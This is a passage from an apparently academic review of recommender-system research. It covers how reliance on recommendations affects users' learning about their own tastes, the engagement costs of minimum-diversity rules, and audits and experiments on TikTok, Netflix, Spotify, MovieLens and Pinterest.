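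They tested this with the MovieLens 1M dataset, which contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. They selected 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and randomly set aside 20 of the films each person had rated. Simulated versions of these people worked through their remaining films, either choosing for themselves or following a standard recommendation algorithm. After each film, the simulation recorded which of the 20 the algorithm or the user would pick, and compared the person's real rating of it with their highest rating among the 20. This avoids guessing how much someone would have liked a film they never rated.

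The algorithm soon made better choices than even a user who already knew their own tastes, as estimated from each film's average rating and 50 descriptive tags. People with moderately unusual tastes gained most. Average ratings already served mainstream users well, and data about others was less useful for people with very unusual tastes.

Although dependent users chose better than self-exploring users when they had the algorithm, they learnt less about their own preferences. Their beliefs moved less from the starting point, and their counterfactual regret was consistently higher, meaning that they chose worse without the algorithm. The regret result is more informative, because beliefs can move a long way without becoming more accurate.

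The algorithm quickly settles on what it predicts the user will like, much as a platform that learns optimally stops showing new topics. The user then sees too little variation to work out which features they care about.

### Switching the recommender off at random

Rafieian and Zuo also simulated a recommender that is unavailable in randomly selected periods, when users have to choose for themselves. With the recommender off 30% of the time, counterfactual regret was close to that of self-exploring users, while actual regret stayed close to that of fully dependent users. Users thus recovered most of the lost learning with little increase in actual regret. Some of these policies led to less regret than complete self-exploration on both measures.

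This result depends on how people choose without recommendations. The simulated users follow Thompson sampling, so they experiment with features they are unsure about. The risk-averse users in Aridor and colleagues' model would probably go back to something familiar and learn much less. Rafieian and Zuo suggest checking their findings with a long randomised experiment, which could also show which model describes users more accurately.

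The simulations also assume that users learn about their tastes only by consuming things, never from the recommendations themselves. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question their identity. Someone who keeps seeing gardening videos may wonder whether they are becoming a gardener, even if they skip them all. If so, the simulations overstate the harm of depending on recommendations. However, *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner) reports a related problem in people learning categories, a task that doesn't involve their own tastes.

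### How a provider can slow or stop learning

A recommender that shares the user's goals limits learning only as a side effect. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) studies a provider that may gain from limiting what consumers learn. The provider offers bundles, such as playlists or films with several attributes, and the consumer knows only how much they enjoyed each bundle as a whole. The consumer estimates the value of each component from this history by least-squares regression.

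The consumer revises these estimates after a surprise, meaning a difference between actual and expected enjoyment:

new estimates = old estimates + [Wx / (1 + xᵀWx)] × surprise

where x lists the amount of each component in the bundle. The matrix W describes how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related, given what the consumer has experienced so far.

A provider that knows both the consumer's true tastes and their mistakes about them can keep the consumer from learning by recommending a mix in which the mistakes cancel out. Suppose a listener overestimates their enjoyment of pop by 0.2 and underestimates jazz by 0.2. They would enjoy pop alone less than they expect and jazz alone more. A playlist with equal amounts of each is varied, but on average it is exactly as enjoyable as they expect, so they have no reason to revise either estimate.

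Other bundles can make a mistaken estimate worse. If the playlist is 40% pop and 60% jazz, the listener enjoys it 0.04 more than expected but can't tell which genre caused the difference, so they raise their estimates of both. If they have previously heard each genre once on its own, and the noise has a variance of 1, their estimate of jazz rises by about 0.016 and their estimate of pop, which was already too high, rises by about 0.011.

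Providers rarely know a consumer's mistakes, but they can still use the consumer's history to control how fast the consumer learns. Suppose the listener has heard pop once, jazz once and an equal mix four times. They know fairly well how much they like the mix, but not how much each half contributes. The next table shows the total variance of their two estimates after one more experience, with all experiences scaled to the same size.

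| Next experience | Total variance of the estimates |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Another equal mix | 1.17 |
| Pop alone | 0.88 |
| Pop with a negative amount of jazz | 0.70 |

Della Lena and colleagues call the equal mix a popularity-biased bundle. It repeats the dominant pattern in past consumption, which is the leading eigenvector of the matrix that records what the consumer has had together. They prove that this bundle slows learning the most. The last row shows a correlation-breaking bundle, which follows the least explored pattern and speeds up learning the most in a single step. It includes a negative amount of jazz, which a feed can't show, so a feed would have to approximate it by favouring things the user has rarely had together. Over the long run, the fastest way to learn is to try each component on its own, equally often.

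### When teaching the consumer pays

Della Lena and colleagues then consider a monopolist that sells to the consumer in two periods and charges what the consumer believes each bundle is worth. If the monopolist knows the consumer's true tastes, future profits matter enough, and experience is informative enough, it compares the highest profit margin possible under the consumer's current beliefs with the highest possible under their true tastes.

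For example, assume that costs are zero and that a listener currently values jazz at 0.6 but would value it at 0.8 if they knew their own tastes. If they overvalue pop at 0.9, the monopolist protects that belief and keeps selling them pop. If they value pop at only 0.75, the monopolist earns more by helping them discover jazz. Helping a consumer learn is profitable only when the monopolist would earn more from them once they know their tastes than while they are mistaken.

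A provider that knows neither the consumer's tastes nor their mistakes has to choose a bundle based on whether it expects them to be pleasantly surprised or disappointed. What the consumer will pay for the same bundle next time changes by a fraction xᵀWx/(1 + xᵀWx) of the surprise. For the listener in the table, this fraction is one-sixth for another equal mix, three-eighths for pop alone and one-half for the correlation-breaking bundle. A provider that expects disappointment therefore chooses the popularity-biased bundle to limit the fall in what the consumer will pay, while one that expects a pleasant surprise chooses the correlation-breaking bundle to maximise the rise.

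This result assumes that the provider expects the same surprise from every bundle. That is inconsistent with the rest of the model, where the expected surprise depends on the bundle's contents and changes sign if the contents are reversed. The assumption would make sense if consumers misjudged some baseline enjoyment that comes with any bundle, but the main model rules that out. The result is therefore better evidence of the direction of the provider's incentive than of the exact bundle it would choose.

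Mistaken beliefs also reduce total welfare. When consumers overvalue something, the higher price they pay is only a transfer to the monopolist, but they may also end up with a bundle that suits them less well, which benefits nobody. Because a feed is free, only the loss from a less suitable bundle applies directly.

Della Lena and colleagues give Netflix's "Top 10" lists as an example of popularity bias and Spotify's "Discover Weekly" playlist as one of correlation-breaking. But popularity in their model refers to patterns in one consumer's own history, not in the whole audience's. Someone who has only ever listened to opera could learn more from a chart of current hits than from any other playlist, and would learn very little from a feed of obscure operas.

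## What minimum-diversity rules cost in engagement

A regulator, or a platform that wants to avoid narrow feeds, can require a minimum of variety and let the recommender maximise engagement within that limit. The simplest rule reserves part of the feed. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of items from their favourite category and 40% of items from an alternative. If the alternative must fill 20% of the feed, the average click rate falls from 0.60 to

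0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The loss is 0.04, or 6.7% of clicks. In general, reserving a share s of the feed for the alternative category reduces engagement by a fraction s(a − b)/a, where a and b are the click rates for the favourite and the alternative. The loss is small if the user likes the two categories almost equally.

This calculation assumes fixed click rates and a platform that was already showing the best feed. If users get bored, a minimum-diversity rule can raise engagement. In the earlier satiation example, the myopic policy never showed a second category with a base appeal of 0.6, and average engagement was 0.700 a round. Forcing it to show that category one round in five would raise the average to 0.736. The best schedule already shows the category one round in four, so the rule would not reduce engagement on a platform that follows that schedule.

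### A cap on personalisation

Borgs and colleagues propose a rule that compares users with each other. Each user's share of every category must be at least γ times the average share across all users:

p_i(j) ≥ γ · p̄(j)

where p_i(j) is the share of category j in user i's feed and p̄(j) is the average. At γ = 0 there is no limit on personalisation, and at γ = 1 everyone gets the same mix. A regulator doesn't have to decide how much fashion or foreign news each person should see, and a category that nobody wants can disappear.

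They first considered a more obvious rule, under which a category's share of any user's feed may not differ from the average by more than a fixed amount. Suppose 80% of users like only sport, 20% like only politics, and the permitted gap is 20 percentage points. The platform then maximises engagement by showing sports fans only sport and filling 75% of politics fans' feeds with sport, so only the politics fans are shown content they don't like.

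The cap spreads the cost more evenly. For two groups that each like one category, Borgs and colleagues prove that when γ is at most ½, a share γ of the optimal feed matches the tastes of the whole population and the rest comes from the user's favourite category. The table applies this result to the same population, but with every user clicking on 60% of items from their favourite category and 40% from the other. The last two rows extend the calculation beyond γ = ½.

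| γ | Politics in a sports fan's feed | Politics in a politics fan's feed | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 80% | 0.584 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.568 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 52% | 0.562 |
| Above 0.625 | 0% | 0% | 0.560 |

When γ is above 0.625, the platform loses the fewest clicks by dropping politics altogether. This complies with the cap because identical feeds always satisfy it, even if they contain a single category. Dropping politics loses 0.04 clicks per item however strict the cap is, while mixing the feeds loses 0.064γ, which is larger above this threshold. Individual diversity is then zero, as it was without any rule, and aggregate diversity is lower than it was.

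This switch happens at a lower γ if the minority's preference is weaker. If politics fans clicked on 50% of political items and 40% of sport, the platform would drop politics at any γ above about 0.42. The cap also adds little exposure for small niches. If 1% of users like silent films and γ is 0.5, everyone else sees one silent film in every 200 items.

### Paying a penalty instead

In a second version, the platform may break the cap but incurs a penalty of η for each unit by which a user's share of a category falls short. It will break the cap whenever the penalty is smaller than the loss from complying.

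The penalty can bring back the unequal burden that the cap was meant to avoid. In the sport and politics example with γ = 0.5, the formula implies that the platform ignores the rule if η is below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.32, it fills 44% of politics fans' feeds with sport but still shows sports fans no politics. It complies fully only above 0.32. The asymmetry arises because the requirement depends on the average feed. Showing politics fans more sport lowers the average share of politics, and with it the amount of politics that the rule requires for sports fans, whereas showing sports fans more politics raises both.

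Borgs and colleagues also consider an auditor who sees only the items the platform showed, not the probabilities it used to choose them. At the end of the period, the auditor calculates each topic's share of each user's feed and penalises any shortfall. The best policy may then depend on what the user has already seen, since a platform that has shown too little politics can show more before the audit.

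### Learning under the cap, and a test on film ratings

The platform has to learn what people like while obeying the rule. With n users, k categories and T rounds, Borgs and colleagues' algorithm has a total regret of about n√(kT) when γ is below 1. The average loss per recommendation is therefore about √(k/T), which halves when the number of rounds quadruples. At γ = 1, the platform needs to learn only which category is best for the population, and total regret falls to about √(nkT). For two categories and γ up to ½, Borgs and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs.

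Regret here is measured against the best policy that obeys the rule, so low regret doesn't show that the rule is cheap.

Borgs and colleagues estimated the cost using 58 randomly selected MovieLens users and 18 film genres, treating each user's average rating for a genre as the reward for showing it. With only thrillers and romance to choose from, the feeds of thriller lovers and romance lovers became identical at a γ of about 0.9. With thrillers and horror, which appeal to more similar audiences, this happened at about 0.6. Under the penalty version, users lost more utility with thrillers and romance than with thrillers and horror, and lost the most when all 18 genres were available. Borgs and colleagues plot these losses without giving numbers and call them minor.

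Using film ratings probably makes the losses look smaller than they would be in a feed. Average ratings differ little between genres. Someone who gives thrillers 4 stars on average and romance 3.5 would lose only 2.5% of their utility if romance replaced thrillers in 20% of the feed. People also rate mainly films they chose to watch, so a user who avoids most romance but loved the two romantic films they saw would appear to be a romance fan.

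### A minimum of every type on a social network

A rule can guarantee every user some content of each type. *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (Baumann, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) models a network like Twitter, where people see posts that the platform inserts into their feeds and posts that the accounts they follow have passed on.

The platform can insert one tweet per user in each round and chooses its type. Each user retweets each type with a fixed probability, and followers are less likely to see the retweet the more accounts they follow. Engagement is the expected number of retweets once the flow of tweets has settled down. Diversity is the smallest number of tweets of any one type that any user sees per round, so it is zero if even one user never sees one of the types.

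Without a diversity rule, the platform inserts only the type of content for each user that leads to the most retweets overall. This may not be the user's favourite, because the platform also counts retweets by the user's followers, their followers and so on.

Now suppose that everyone must see at least d tweets of every type per round. With K types, Baumann and colleagues prove that the fraction of engagement lost is at most

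min{ K·d·(1 − α/β), (K − 1)·d }

where every user's average retweet probability across types is at least α, and no retweet probability exceeds β. With four types and d = 0.05, the loss is never more than 15%. If α is 1% and β is 2%, it is at most 10%. The loss is small when people retweet most types about equally often.

The bound is the same as it would be if nobody followed anyone, so retweeting never makes the worst case worse. Retweeting can help, because tweets that arrive through the accounts a user follows count towards the minimum. If those accounts retweet a type 30% of the time on average, and everyone sees exactly the minimum, the platform has to insert only 70% of that minimum.

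Baumann and colleagues estimated the trade-off from two sets of tweets posted in the weeks after political events in June 2016, one about abortion (7,284 users) and one about gun control (3,975 users).

| Engagement given up | Minimum per type, abortion data | As a share of an equal split | Minimum per type, gun-control data | As a share of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 12% | 0.025 | 12.5% |
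| 10% | 0.07 | 28% | 0.04 | 20% |

In the abortion data, the actual trade-off was nearly twice as good as the worst-case bound, which would allow a minimum of only 0.017 for a 5% loss. Typical retweet probabilities were only around 1%, so friends' retweets contributed little to the minimum. The improvement probably arose mostly because users were willing to retweet more than one type. When Baumann and colleagues multiplied the retweet probabilities by 10 or 30, a 5% loss allowed a minimum of at least 0.06.

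These minimums do not guarantee that anyone sees opposing views. An algorithm grouped hashtags into types by how often they appeared together, and in the abortion data it put #prolife and #prochoice in the same type. A user could therefore receive the required amount of all four types and still read only one side of the debate.

### An entropy floor when tastes adapt

Both models assume fixed tastes. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, drop this assumption and require the entropy of a user's consumption to stay above a floor. In each round, the platform shows a menu of k items and the user picks one. The chance of picking item i is

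f_i(v) / Σ f_j(v)

where the sum covers the items on the menu, v lists the shares of each item in the user's past choices, and f_i is a score between 0 and 1 that can depend on that history in complicated ways. The floor applies to what the user picks, not to what the platform shows. The platform's reward for each item can change from round to round.

How well the platform can do depends on the standard of comparison. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can reliably match the best fixed way of choosing menus. Some menus produce good results only later, and only if the platform has used them from the start to shape the user's tastes. By the time the platform finds out which menus it should have started with, it may be unable to undo the effects of starting with others.

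The benchmark therefore includes only patterns of consumption that the platform could bring about immediately, whatever the user had chosen before. Measured against the best such pattern that also meets the diversity floor, the algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The algorithm begins by repeatedly offering whatever the user has chosen least, which keeps their history close to an even mix while it estimates how their tastes respond.

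The benchmark leaves out acquired tastes. Suppose menus have two items and a user's score for jazz is 0.1 when it is unfamiliar and 1 when it is familiar, while everything else always scores 1. A newcomer picks jazz 9% of the time when it is on the menu, and an experienced listener picks it half the time. The benchmark includes only the shares of choices that are possible whatever the user's history, so it caps jazz at 9% of choices.

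If no item's score is ever too low, the benchmark contains a close approximation to every consumption pattern with high enough entropy. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for diversity rules, since a platform can optimise over varied consumption but can't reliably optimise over patterns that lead users down "rabbit holes". But the platform's problem becomes easier because narrow feeds are removed from the comparison, so the result does not show how much engagement those feeds would have generated.

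### When users forget old choices

In the 2022 model, a choice made years ago counts as much as yesterday's. After 1,000 choices, it takes another 1,000 to halve the weight of the first 1,000. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) instead multiplies the weight of old choices by a constant factor each round. If that factor is 0.99, their weight halves in 69 rounds, so the platform can lead a user towards one kind of content, measure the resulting engagement and lead them away again.

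This greatly widens what the platform can achieve if liking tracks familiarity, meaning that each item's score stays within a fixed multiple of

λ + (1 − λ)·v_i

where λ is the small appeal of an item the user has never chosen. For memories that are long but still short compared with the whole relationship, the platform can then compete with almost every possible pattern of consumption, including those in which the user picks the most profitable item in nearly every round.

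In an example with 100 items, menus of two and λ = 0.01, where scores exactly equal the formula, the platform puts its most profitable item on every menu, next to whichever item the user has chosen least. At first the user picks the profitable item half the time, but each time they choose it they become more likely to choose it again, and its share eventually rises to about 99%. An entropy floor would prevent this, so it would reduce engagement for a platform whose users forget.

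The 2024 paper also shows that such results need an assumption about how tastes respond to exposure. Without one, finding the best self-sustaining pattern of consumption is NP-hard, even for a platform that knows exactly how tastes change. Agarwal and Brown prove that if memory is very short and tastes respond arbitrarily, no algorithm can avoid an extremely long period of large losses.

### The same user under four rules

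The form of a rule affects which categories benefit. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of football videos, 55% of rugby videos and 20% of opera videos. The platform knows these rates and maximises clicks under one of four rules. For the cap, assume the average feed on the platform is 50% football, 40% rugby and 10% opera.

| Rule | Football | Rugby | Opera | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of each category | 80% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
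| Cap with γ = 0.5 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Entropy of the feed at least 0.5 | 80% | 20% | Almost none | 1.7% |
| Penalty of 0.1 per unit short of 10% | 90% | 10% | None | 0.8%, plus the penalty |

An entropy floor on exposure reduces engagement little because the platform can meet it with the user's second-favourite category. The optimal share of each category is proportional to e^(r/θ), where r is its click rate and θ is set so that the feed just meets the floor. In this example, opera gets about one item in 80,000. The penalty has a similar effect, since the platform accepts the penalty on the categories the user is least likely to click on.

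Only the minimum guarantees opera a place regardless of what other users watch, and it reduces engagement the most. Its effect depends heavily on how the rule defines categories. If football and rugby counted as a single sport category, the platform could drop rugby.

### Exposure without discovery

A platform can satisfy all four rules with videos the user scrolls past, because none of the rules requires the opera videos to be good, to suit someone new to opera, or to appear above the bottom of the page.

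Agarwal and Brown's entropy floor counts choices, which removes this loophole but opens another. The platform can get a user to choose opera by offering it next to something they like just as little. In their model, an item with a score of 0.1 is chosen 9% of the time against one with a score of 1, but half the time against another with a score of 0.1. The model assumes the user always picks something, though a real user could close the app.

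Even so, forced exposure can help the platform discover users' tastes if it uses their responses. In the earlier worked example, the platform dropped the new topic for a quarter of the users who would have preferred it, and eventually averaged 0.675 likes per item. If each topic had to fill at least 5% of the feed, the platform would eventually learn everyone's taste and average 0.685. The long-run gain disappears if the floor is above about 8%. The discounted total still falls, since the original policy maximised it, but a small floor reduces engagement by less than the two-category calculation suggests.

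A minimum-diversity rule can provide this information, but it keeps showing users the new topic even if they turn out to dislike it. A temporary trial such as PEAR's stops once the platform has learned whether they like it. If the aim is for users to learn about their own tastes, switching the recommender off at random may work better than either.

A small floor also does little for acquired tastes. In the earlier pop and jazz example, enjoyment of jazz would reach only 0.14 if jazz filled 5% of the feed, so listeners would keep skipping it. A 20% floor would raise enjoyment of jazz to 0.50 and make pop less stale, increasing average enjoyment from 0.50 to 0.74.

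Existing law does not necessarily require variety. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. This restricts how platforms select content, but the selection can still be narrow. A feed of the most popular videos, identical for everyone, would satisfy Borgs and colleagues' strictest cap even if every video were about football. A chronological feed is only as varied as the accounts the user follows.

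## What audits and experiments on real platforms show

Researchers outside a platform cannot see what it has inferred about its users or why it recommends each item. They can audit it by running automated accounts or by studying viewing histories that users donate. Platforms can run randomised experiments, sometimes with academic partners, and these give better evidence of cause and effect. But most of these experiments measure engagement or aggregate diversity, and only a few measure the range of content that one person sees.

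### How quickly TikTok's feed narrows

*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) describes a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run automated accounts that imitate users. Each bot engaged with TikTok's "For You" feed according to an assigned interest. The feed then showed far more content matching that interest, and most of this amplification typically happened within the first 200 videos. Its strength and timing varied by interest. TikTok kept some variety in the feed, but hashtag diversity fell sharply as amplification rose.

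Bots have no tastes that exposure could change, so this narrowing must come from the system's selection of content. Such selection can lead to a filter bubble, but the narrowing is not evidence for or against echo chambers. It fits the basic model and nearly every other model in which the platform learns what a user likes, so it provides little evidence for choosing between them.

Hashtag diversity falls partly because the bot's interest fills more of the feed, which lowers entropy even if no other topic disappears. If 20 other topics share the rest of the feed equally, and the bot's interest grows from 20% to 60% of the feed, entropy falls from 2.90 to 1.87. That is equivalent to going from about 18 equally common topics to 6.5.

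Bots also send clearer signals than people do. They never get bored or watch something out of character because a friend sent it, so a real user's feed probably narrows more slowly. A few hundred videos are too few to show whether the missing topics are gone permanently.

### Trying to make a topic go away

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, studied how TikTok responds when a user no longer wants to see a topic. They found a way to run controlled experiments on the mobile app, using accounts that could send explicit signals and implicit ones, such as how long they watched a video. Both kinds changed how much personalised content an account saw. The most effective explicit signal was marking a video as "Not Interested", an option that TikTok makes hard to find. Once accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic, the topic again dominated many of their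 feeds.

In the basic model, a platform that drops a topic never shows it again, but TikTok's system evidently returns to topics an account has rejected. It may give more weight to recent behaviour than to old, so that the effect of a rejection fades. A platform that expects tastes to change would do the same.

Forgetting of this kind makes one unlucky skip less likely to remove a topic permanently. But it doesn't make feeds varied, since the returning topic crowded out others. Kaplan and colleagues' result also shows a gap between engagement and utility, because the effect of "Not Interested" often didn't last, even though it is about as direct a statement of what someone wants as a platform can get.

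### How much of a new user's feed is exploitation

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure exploration and exploitation directly. They used viewing histories from 347 people who had requested their data from TikTok under European privacy law and donated it to researchers. They analysed the first 1,000 videos watched by each of the 220 people who had seen at least that many.

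TikTok doesn't reveal why it recommends a video, so they inferred it from the user's past. They labelled a video as exploitation if it met at least one of seven conditions:

- It had the same creator as any of the previous 50 videos.
- It had the same creator as one of those 50 that the user had liked, or shared a hashtag with one (two conditions).
- It had the same creator as one of those 50 that the user had watched to the end, or shared a hashtag with one (two conditions).
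- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favourite.
- It was linked to an account that the user followed.

They labelled everything else as exploration.

Just over half of the videos met at least one condition, but some matches are coincidences because unrelated videos often share hashtags. To measure this, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between users, keeping each video's position in the sequence, and found that 20% still counted as exploitation. They concluded that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations. The lower figure comes from subtracting the full 20% from the total, which is too much because some of the coincidental matches would be videos that TikTok had also chosen on purpose. If 20% of the videos that are not exploitation match by coincidence, the true share is about 38%.

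They also ran five bots that skipped, watched, liked and followed at random. About 31% of the videos shown to the bots counted as exploitation, between the figures for shuffled and real feeds, as one would expect.

For real users, the share of exploitation rose over the first 100 or so videos and then stayed roughly constant. This is hard to reconcile with a platform that explores for a while and then settles on one category for good, because the share would then keep rising towards 100%.

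But the labels measure resemblance to past viewing, whereas exploration in the bandit sense means showing something whose appeal is uncertain. A video that shares no hashtag with the user's earlier favourites counts as exploration here, even if it is a comedy clip that almost everybody enjoys or TikTok matched it to the user by its images or sound. The share of deliberate exploration could therefore be much smaller than the remaining 50% to 70%.

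The labels also limit what the study can show about the causes of personalisation. In the quarter of users with the most exploitation, 74% of videos were labelled as exploitation, compared with 31% in the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14% of videos and the second liked 3%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that liking and following drive personalisation on TikTok. Yet someone who never likes, saves or follows anything can't meet four of the seven conditions for the label, so some of the difference would appear even if TikTok ignored those actions.

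### Feeds with less personalisation

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) reports a two-week experiment with 88 TikTok users. They used their normal feed in the first week and a less personalised one in the second, answered daily surveys, and sent screenshots of their usage statistics. With less personalisation, they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and enjoyed it less. They also reported better control over their use.

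Use and enjoyment fell together, which suggests that engagement carries some information about utility. Self-control improved, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the same feed can also hold people's attention by tempting their impulsive side.

The study is small, and everyone used the feeds in the same order, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have affected the results. One week is also very short if people need time to get used to unfamiliar content, as Knight argues about platforms' own tests. Removing personalisation is also different from exploration, because a feed chosen for everyone may consist mostly of popular videos, and the platform needn't use the responses to learn about any particular user.

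The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues is more informative about individual diversity, because it compared two sets of recommendations over the same period and measured the range of podcasts each person played. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9% and narrowed each listener's range.

The basic model predicts this when a system has useful information about people's tastes. But both groups received recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether listeners would have found a wider or narrower range without recommendations, the baseline that matters in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*.

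### Better predictions at Netflix

The largest experiment tested improvements to an already personalised system. From February to April 2025, Netflix froze the recommendation algorithm for some subscribers and gave others each improvement as engineers released it. Aridor and colleagues analysed the results for 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days. The improvements included new model designs, different weights on actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and specialised rankings for particular parts of the interface. None was designed to favour popular or unpopular titles.

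| Outcome | Change relative to the frozen algorithm |
|---|---|
| Herfindahl index of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Herfindahl index of plays | −1.2% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Recommendations and plays moved away from the top 5% of titles by popularity, mostly towards titles between the median and the top 5%. The bottom half of the catalogue hardly gained. Concentration fell much less for plays than for recommendations, probably because people also search for popular titles or continue series they have started.

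Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a recommender suggests a hit when it can't identify a user's best match. As the algorithm improves, it needs less data to find a good match. Titles in the middle benefit most because they have enough viewers for the algorithm to learn from, while hits already reach the people who want them. The bottom half's lack of progress also fits the theorem that a platform maximising clicks neglects rare tastes.

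These results measure aggregate diversity, not the range of genres each subscriber watched. The closest proxy for individual diversity is the number of different titles per user, which rose by about twice as much as plays did. Users therefore became a little more likely to play something different instead of another episode of the same series. But the number of titles doesn't distinguish ten thrillers from ten films in different genres.

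With the improved system, users finished or watched at least 30 minutes of 1.3% more titles, but the share of their titles that met this threshold fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the system led people to try additional titles that suited them less well than the ones they would have watched anyway.

All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. The experiment's random assignment and size make its basic findings credible, but outsiders can't check the data or report other outcomes, such as entropy over genres.

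### What random recommendations would do

Netflix researchers have also estimated the effects of changes too drastic to test on subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a statistical model of choice to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. In the model, a title's appeal depends on what the user has watched before and increases if Netflix recommends it. They then used the model to simulate viewing under simpler recommenders.

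Replacing Netflix's current system with random recommendations reduced engagement by 16%, but lowered the Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated viewing is, by only 2.5%. Going back to matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, reduced engagement by 4% and raised the index by 37.5%. A more accurate system can therefore spread viewing more widely than a less accurate one, and the current system spreads it almost as widely as random recommendations do.

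Random recommendations are an extreme form of exploration, so the 16% gives some idea of the initial loss from indiscriminate exploration. The figure is an extrapolation, and it leaves out any benefit from what Netflix would learn. To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, making some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. But the changes were no bigger than in Netflix's routine tests, so this result is only weak evidence that the model is accurate for a homepage filled at random.

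The model also depends on a small amount of real exploration. Netflix's system randomly varies some recommendations in order to learn, and Zielnicki and colleagues used this variation to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's own tastes. This shows that a leading commercial system explores deliberately, but not how much or how far from a user's known interests.

### Why people follow recommendations

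A recommendation can work by reminding people that something exists or by persuading them that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films the site would have been most likely to recommend into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It asked users what they expected of films in the second, which drew attention to those films without recommending them. It did neither for the third.

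Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the control group. Drawing attention to a film raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points, to 3.0%. Most of the effect of a recommendation therefore came from information about the film. Recommendations made users less uncertain about films they had known little about, and brought their expectations closer to the site's predictions. They also raised the share of films whose details pages users opened, from 1.2% in the control group to 5.7%.

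These findings support the models in which users are still learning what they like. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, people stay close to what they know because they learn about similar items from each item they try. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues found such a link in the MovieLens data, where people changed their expectations of similar films after watching a film but not after only receiving a recommendation.

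If this holds more widely, recommending a jazz documentary to someone may lead them to watch it, but won't change what they expect of other jazz documentaries until they watch it. This is another reason why a rule that counts only what a platform recommends might do little to broaden anyone's tastes.

The experiment can't show whether recommendations widened or narrowed people's viewing overall. It randomised films rather than users, so everybody received recommendations throughout.

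### Live tests of exploration

Exploration is difficult to evaluate with a standard A/B test, which compares users who get a new version of a system with users who keep the old one. Its benefits arrive late and spread to the comparison group. If users of the new version help a platform discover that a new video is good, the platform can recommend that video to everyone. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), a team at Google, write that A/B tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement.

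They therefore ran an experiment that divided the content as well as the users. Each group of users saw only its own portion of the catalogue, so one group's discoveries could not spread to another. More exploration increased the number of new items that found an audience. A separate four-week test removed part of the catalogue for some users and linked a larger stock of such items to a better user experience.

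Bi and colleagues also tested an exploration method called the neural linear bandit. A neural network turns each possible recommendation into a list of features, and a linear model uses those features to predict the user's response. The linear model also measures the uncertainty of each prediction, which is high for items unlike those the system has already tried. The system can then favour items whose appeal is uncertain, as the Gittins index does.

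In a six-week test, this method raised the number of different topics per user by 1.25%. A user with 40 topics would gain half a topic on average. The result shows that exploration on a live platform can directly but slightly widen what each user sees, but six weeks is too short to know whether users kept the new topics.

Most exploration in deployed systems aims to find out whether a new item is any good. A platform can do this without showing anyone an unfamiliar topic, for example by testing a new football video on people who already watch football. Their feeds then contain newer videos but no more topics than before.

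Pinterest, where users save images and videos, has built its system around this problem. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how it chooses which new items to test. A model predicts the rate α at which people will engage with an item, and Pinterest combines this with the response so far:

estimated rate = (αN + e) / (N + n)

where n is the number of times Pinterest has shown the item, e is the number of positive responses, and N sets how much weight the prediction gets. If α is 5%, N is 200 and an item gets two positive responses from 100 showings, the estimate falls to 4%. Testing ends when the item has enough positive responses, or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is below a threshold. The second condition works like the stopping rule in the basic model, except that Pinterest stops testing the item on everybody at once.

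To measure the value of new content, Pinterest prevented one group of users from seeing anything created after the experiment began. It removed an equal amount of content at random for the other group, so that neither had more to choose from. Access to new content reduced engagement somewhat at first, but gains in retention later outweighed the loss. This supports the idea that exploration gives up some engagement in the short term for a larger benefit later, which a short test would have missed.

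Gudmundsson and colleagues report that, across Pinterest's catalogue, the number of times users saw new items has risen 350% since 2024, and the range of content providers has widened. They also found that much of new items' disadvantage came from prediction errors. The models relied on past engagement, which new items don't have, and so underestimated them. Randomly hiding this information during training made the models rely more on the content itself. More accurate predictions then reduced the need for deliberate exploration.

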